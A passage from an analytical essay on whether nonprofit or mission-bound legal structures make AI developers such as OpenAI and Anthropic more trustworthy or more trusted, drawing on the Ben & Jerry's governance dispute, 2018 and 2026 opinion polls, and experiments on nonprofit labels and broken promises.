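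Legal form can also change conduct in ways that defeat its purpose. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors, who choose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, legal scholars' summary of their own research, calls such people "mission guardians" and finds them at only two other firms, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2021 the Ben & Jerry's directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, because they thought selling there conflicted with the mission. Boycotts, lawsuits and billions of dollars in losses for Unilever followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli partner a permanent right to sell the ice cream.

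The scholars conclude that guardians can do too much as well as too little, and they think OpenAI's directors made the same kind of mistake by dismissing Altman in 2023. This is a fair warning about guardians who act suddenly and without allies, but weaker evidence that guardians are useless. For about two decades before 2021, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors settled their disagreements in private, and the directors may have won some of them.

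## Whether public trust follows legal form

A legal form that improves conduct only a little could still be useful if it helped people decide which developers to trust, but it could also mislead them. Trust is people's confidence in an organisation, while trustworthiness is whether the organisation deserves it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that more trust is the wrong goal, because trust does good only when people place it in those who deserve it.

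Suppose testing a new AI model would cost a hospital $200,000 and catch 80% of dangerous faults, and an undetected fault would cost $10 million. If 1% of a developer's models have a dangerous fault, testing prevents an average loss of $80,000, so the hospital saves $120,000 by trusting the developer and skipping the tests. If 10% do, testing prevents an average loss of $800,000, so skipping the tests leaves the hospital $600,000 worse off. A label such as "nonprofit" would therefore be harmful if it led hospitals to trust careless developers as much as careful ones. Legislators could make the same mistake on a larger scale by excusing a charity from inspection.

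Undeserved distrust also does harm. The hospital wastes $120,000 if it tests the careful developer's model, and people who distrust a careful developer may ignore its warnings.

### OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2018

In June 2018 OpenAI was purely a nonprofit, and most Americans had never heard of it. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) describes an online survey that month, which asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". Half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military and 44% in tech companies. Respondents had slightly less confidence in "a non-profit AI research organization (e.g., OpenAI)" than in universities or the military, and about as much as in tech companies.

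This is close to a test of the word "nonprofit" on its own, because OpenAI had almost no public record for people to judge. The word gave OpenAI no clear advantage. But the test was not very sensitive. Each person rated only five of the 15 organisations, so about 670 people rated each one, and chance alone could produce a gap of about five points between two of them. Respondents could also open a note saying that OpenAI had "backing from tech investors" and sought to develop safe AI, which gave them one reason for doubt and one for confidence.

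Distrust of profit does not seem to fully explain the high ratings for universities and the military, because governments don't earn profits for owners either and they were rated badly. When respondents were asked about managing AI rather than developing it, 41% had confidence in tech companies and only 26% in the federal government. An organisation's own reputation could also matter more than its category. More than four in ten people had no confidence at all in Facebook, which had just been through a scandal over its users' data.

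### Six polls from 2026

By 2026 pollsters often asked about AI companies but seldom about their legal form. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers trust in the companies' leaders, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers whether companies can manage AI responsibly on their own. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about political parties instead, in a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

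Three other polls named particular developers or their chief executives: Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026); a CNBC survey of young adults, reported in Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*; and a survey of voters by the polling firm co/efficient, published in Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026).

| Poll | Who answered, and when (2026) | Question | Result |
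|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults; published September 30 | How much they trust the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or none |
| CBS News and YouGov | 2,051 US adults; September 16–18 | Whether AI companies will manage AI responsibly by themselves | People tended to think not |
| AP-NORC | US adults; October | Which political party they trust on AI | About 40% trusted neither |
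| Verasight | 1,690 US adults; June 18–19 | Whom they trust more to determine whether "the model" is safe | 30% the government; 14% Anthropic; 56% not familiar enough to say |
| CNBC and Generation Lab | 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34; August | Whom they trust to act responsibly on AI | Majorities distrusted all nine executives named |
| co/efficient | 1,566 registered voters; May 2–4 | Which of eight companies they trust most to develop AI responsibly | 59% none or unsure; Google led with 10% |

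The Quinnipiac and CBS results cover the whole industry, so they don't show whether people prefer one kind of developer to another, but they do show how much distrust any developer has to overcome. Some of that distrust concerns the problem a mission lock should solve. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives results from a May survey of 1,048 adults by the polling company Morning Consult. 31% of respondents agreed that AI companies put profit before the public good, and only 13% thought they sincerely wanted to limit the harm their products do.

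Verasight asked its question in the same month that the government restricted Anthropic's newest models. Among people with an opinion, about two-thirds trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge a model's safety. Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say in such disputes, without naming a company. The government got 49% and AI companies got 15%, almost the same share that Anthropic got when it was named. The two questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but there is no sign that people trusted Anthropic more because it is bound to a mission.

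People also gave AI companies little credit for proposing regulation. In a Verasight survey, 43% of respondents thought the rules AI companies had suggested for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Anthropic has presented its support for binding rules as a sign of good faith, but most Americans are unlikely to see it that way.

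In the CNBC survey, 76% of young adults distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports distrust of 69% for OpenAI's Sam Altman, 70% for Elon Musk and 71% for Mark Zuckerberg. The figure was 74% for Sundar Pichai, who heads Google's parent company, and 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Distrust therefore averaged about 73% for Amodei and Altman, who lead mission-bound developers, and 70% for the four leaders of ordinary companies.

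That small gap means little. Nadella's 35% trust and 65% distrust add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say they didn't know who someone was. A 20-year-old who had never heard of Amodei probably chose "don't trust". Young Americans are also wary of AI itself. According to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026), the Pew Research Center found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about it, the first majority since Pew began asking.

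Most people want outside checks on AI developers. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed the companies down, and in Verasight's survey 89% wanted outside evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release. Many want oversight even from institutions they distrust. In the co/efficient poll, 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation, although 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly.

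### Familiarity or legal form

No legal form did well in the co/efficient poll, so it is only weak evidence against mission-bound developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the eight companies, and neither beat Google's 10%. But the seven companies other than Google shared 31%, an average of little more than 4% each. The remaining 59% of respondents named nobody, and they include both people who rejected all eight companies and people who didn't know.

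OpenAI and Anthropic did worse in the poll's general ratings. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by an average of 20 points, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively, by between 20 and 42 points. Among their leaders, net ratings were −3 for Nadella, −33 for Amodei, −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg. If voters cared much about mission locks, the two developers that have them should not have ended up in the same group as Meta and xAI.

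Veleonis attributes the divide to what the companies sell. Voters knew Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft for shopping, phones, search and office software, and the others for AI or social media. In the same poll, 54% chose Google as the company they trusted most for online search. Someone who has used Google's search engine for 20 years may be inclined to trust its AI without knowing who can dismiss the company's directors.

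Morning Consult's tracking surveys help separate dislike from ignorance because they let people say they have no opinion. The table shows American adults' answers from March and April 2026, as Laughlin reports them. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Brand | Mission lock | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | No | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
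| Microsoft Copilot | No | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | Yes | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | No | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

Only 17% of Americans said they trusted Anthropic, less than half the share who trusted Gemini, mostly because so few had an opinion of Anthropic. Among those who did, Anthropic came fairly close to Google and Microsoft. This comparison probably overstates how much Americans would trust Anthropic if more of them knew it, because people who have heard of it are likely to be better off and to use AI more, and Morning Consult found that people with high incomes trust AI brands much more than people with low incomes.

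Familiarity doesn't fully explain the order either, since Meta AI was the best known of the five brands but had the lowest share of trust among people with an opinion. Meta's existing reputation evidently mattered more than its familiarity. The two mission-bound developers ranked below ordinary companies with good reputations and above an ordinary company with a bad one, so a mission lock can't have had a large effect on the order.

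The name used in the question made a bigger difference than that. In the United States, trust in ChatGPT exceeded distrust by 18 points, but trust in OpenAI, which makes it, exceeded distrust by only 9, although the legal form behind both names is the same. Anthropic has a similar problem with its name. In June, 51% of the people Verasight surveyed had heard of Claude, while nearly three-quarters of Morning Consult's respondents had no opinion of Anthropic.

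The two polls also gave opposite results for Anthropic. Within weeks of each other, Morning Consult found 8 points more trust than distrust, while co/efficient found a net negative rating of at least 20 points. Morning Consult asked adults about trust, while co/efficient asked registered voters, by text message and landline, for their general view of each company. When most people barely know a company, small differences in method can change the result a great deal, so a single rating of Anthropic is weak evidence of public opinion.

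Trust in other institutions hints that legal form might matter, but people's contact with an institution seems to explain the differences at least as well. When Morning Consult asked in May who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, hospitals and universities did best. Distrust exceeded trust by 1 point for hospitals and 3 for schools and universities, compared with 14 for AI companies. Many hospitals and most universities are nonprofit or public. But people's own employers and banks were not far behind, at 6 and 7 points, and the federal government came last at 28.

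Public trust also doesn't closely match expert assessments of developers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked Anthropic first on safety, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, but people who had an opinion trusted Google's brand most. A hospital that chose a developer by popularity would be judging Google partly by how well its search engine works.

### What experiments can show

Unlike a poll, an experiment can separate a developer's legal form from its products, chief executive and history by describing made-up companies that differ only in chosen ways. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, conducted with 600 people in Singapore in February 2024.

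The researchers described companies by five features, each with three levels, which gave 243 profiles. Each participant graded 40 of them. The researchers treated the first 13 as practice, without telling the participants, and analysed the other 27, for a total of 16,200 grades.

Transparency mattered most. A company that fully explained how its AI worked scored 1.8 points higher than one that explained nothing, and a partial explanation added about half as much. Benevolence came next. A company that foresaw how its technology would benefit society and listened to its customers scored 1.5 points higher than one that did neither. Following international standards instead of the company's own added 0.6 points, and following national standards added nearly as much. Better performance in difficult conditions added only 0.1. For comparison, a company with the worst level of every feature scored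 about 2.9.

These results suggest what a nonprofit or mission-bound developer would have to do to gain trust, but Prissé and colleagues did not vary legal form. The results also show how easily a company can gain trust without becoming more trustworthy. A company gained 0.7 points for having a vision of how its technology would help society, even if it ignored its customers. Any developer can write down such a vision without giving anyone the power to enforce it. Participants also seem to have rewarded companies just for offering explanations, since nothing in the profiles indicated that ordinary people could understand them.

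More encouragingly, full transparency and benevolence together raised the grade by more than the sum of their separate effects. Prissé and colleagues take this to mean people believe a company's stated good intentions more readily when its actions support them. A developer with a public mission might therefore gain more from publishing its safety committee's decisions than an ordinary company would. But the participants were mostly well educated and lived in Singapore, so the result may not hold for Americans, who trust AI less than people in most Asian countries surveyed do.

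Outside AI, Jennifer Aaker, Kathleen Vohs and Cassie Mogilner (2010) found in three experiments that the nonprofit label made an organization seem warmer but less competent than a for-profit firm, and that people were less willing to buy from it as a result. The difference in willingness to buy disappeared when the nonprofit seemed credible. If this carries over to AI, calling a developer a nonprofit could make people believe that it means well but doubt that it can build a safe model.

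Researchers could directly test whether legal form affects trust in AI developers by describing the same developer to three randomly assigned groups. One group would read that it was a nonprofit, another that it was a company legally bound to a public mission, and the third that it was an ordinary company. Everything else in the descriptions, including the developer's safety record, would be identical, so any difference in trust would come from the label.

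Such a test needs many people. Suppose half of the ordinary company's group trust it, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each group then needs

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people,

or about 4,700 in all. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen risk of a false alarm and chance of detection. Comparing every pair of groups gives chance three opportunities to mislead, and a standard correction for this raises the requirement to about 2,100 people per group.

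Verasight used the same method on a smaller scale for a different question. It told half of its respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed giving a public fund half the stock of AI companies, and the other half only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. With about 845 people in each group, and allowing for the sample's weighting, chance alone could produce a gap of about five points. If a survey of that size can't clearly detect the effect of one of the best-known names in American politics, it would probably miss the effect of the words "public benefit corporation".

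Many respondents would not know what those words mean, so a good experiment would explain them to half of each group. If the label increased trust only after people learned who could dismiss the directors, a developer could gain trust by explaining its structure better. If the label had no effect even with the explanation, the public would not regard legal form as a reason for trust.

### When people think a promise has been broken

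A developer that promises to serve humanity invites people to judge it by that standard. One view is that such promises are risky because they raise expectations, so people are more disappointed if the developer falls short. Another is that a good reputation protects an organization, so people forgive a charity for something they would hold against a company.

Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2021) tested both ideas in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They described an organisation that had committed fraud, exploited women or treated its workers unethically, and told some participants it was a nonprofit and others it was a business. Trust fell further when the organisation was a nonprofit, largely because people had expected better of it. The researchers found no sign of the insurance effect.

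A nonprofit developer can lose more trust than a company after a scandal without ending up less trusted. Suppose 60% of people trust the nonprofit and 50% trust the company, and the same scandal reduces both figures to 35%. The nonprofit has lost 25 points and the company 15, but people now trust them equally. The extra 10 points were the advantage that the nonprofit's promise had given it.

The damage can also spread to organisations that did nothing wrong. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, regularly asks people to rate their trust in charities out of ten. The average fell from 6.7 in 2014 to 5.7 in 2016, after the collapse of Kids Company, a well-known charity, and press exposés of aggressive fundraising, and was still only 6.2 in 2020. Similarly, if people came to see OpenAI's mission as a sham, they might think less of Anthropic's too.

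It is much less clear that public trust has followed legal form. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 52% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of OpenAI after it disbanded its long-term safety team, while 61% had a favourable opinion of Google and 54% of Microsoft. Control by a nonprofit evidently did not make OpenAI more popular than two ordinary companies. But the poll also asked about the disbanding, which may have affected people's answers, and a single poll can't show how far OpenAI's rating had fallen.

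The restructuring of October 2025 offers a better comparison, because Morning Consult was already tracking trust in OpenAI and its rivals. Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's margin of trust over distrust fell by 2.2 points. Meta AI's fell by 5 points and xAI's by 5.5, though neither company had a charity in its structure. If the restructuring had shocked the public, OpenAI's margin should have fallen more than theirs. Average trust in the leading AI brands peaked in the month of the restructuring, but Laughlin links the later decline to layoffs, deepfakes and incidents involving mental health and privacy.

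Elon Musk's lawsuit brought the dispute over OpenAI's promise to a wider audience. After two weeks of the trial, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) described both sides as giving up the "moral high ground", a commentator's judgement that the polls can neither confirm nor refute. The co/efficient poll took place during the trial, so the testimony may have contributed to Altman's net rating of −51, but without a rating from before the trial, nobody can tell how much.

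Echo Group's *AI Governance Trust Crisis* (2026) presents a survey tied more closely to the trial, in which 45% of respondents said their main concern was AI companies putting profit before safety. With only 137 respondents, that figure could be off by more than eight points in either direction. The question also mentioned the trial and its dispute over profit before asking about people's concerns, which probably pushed them towards that answer.

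The most likely reason for the weak reaction is that people can't feel betrayed by a promise they never heard. Participants in Hornsey's experiments read a plain account of what an organisation had done, but most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, and probably few could explain how OpenAI's nonprofit was related to its company. The people most likely to feel let down are those who relied on the promise, such as early donors and researchers who took a job because of it. They are too few to affect a national poll, but a developer can lose staff and money if it disappoints them.

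If the public punishes broken promises severely, a developer that expects to break a promise has a good reason not to make it, so people can take a promise as a sign of sincerity. Severe punishment is therefore not a reason for developers in general to promise less. Suppose a promise raises trust in a developer by 5 points for as long as people believe it, but leaves trust 15 points below where it started if they discover that the developer has broken it. If people notice every breach, the promise raises expected trust only when the chance of breaking it is below 25%, so only a developer careful enough to stay below that would make it.

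The result changes if people discover few breaches, say one in five. A developer that is certain to break its promise then has an 80% chance of keeping the 5 points and a 20% chance of losing 15, so it gains 1 point on average. Careful and careless developers would both make the promise, and people would learn nothing from it. Public anger therefore does little to keep developers honest unless somebody can find out what they did. The yearly disclosures that Not For Private Gain proposes for OpenAI would make promises more informative even if few people read them, because journalists and regulators would read them.

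Amodei does not seem to expect Anthropic's structure to win people over. Common Dreams (2026) reported that in August 2026 he called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. He doubted that a public relations campaign would help, and thought "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might. A cure would be excellent evidence of what Anthropic's models can do and would probably raise trust in the company, but a hospital could not learn from it whether the company had finished testing its next model before releasing it.
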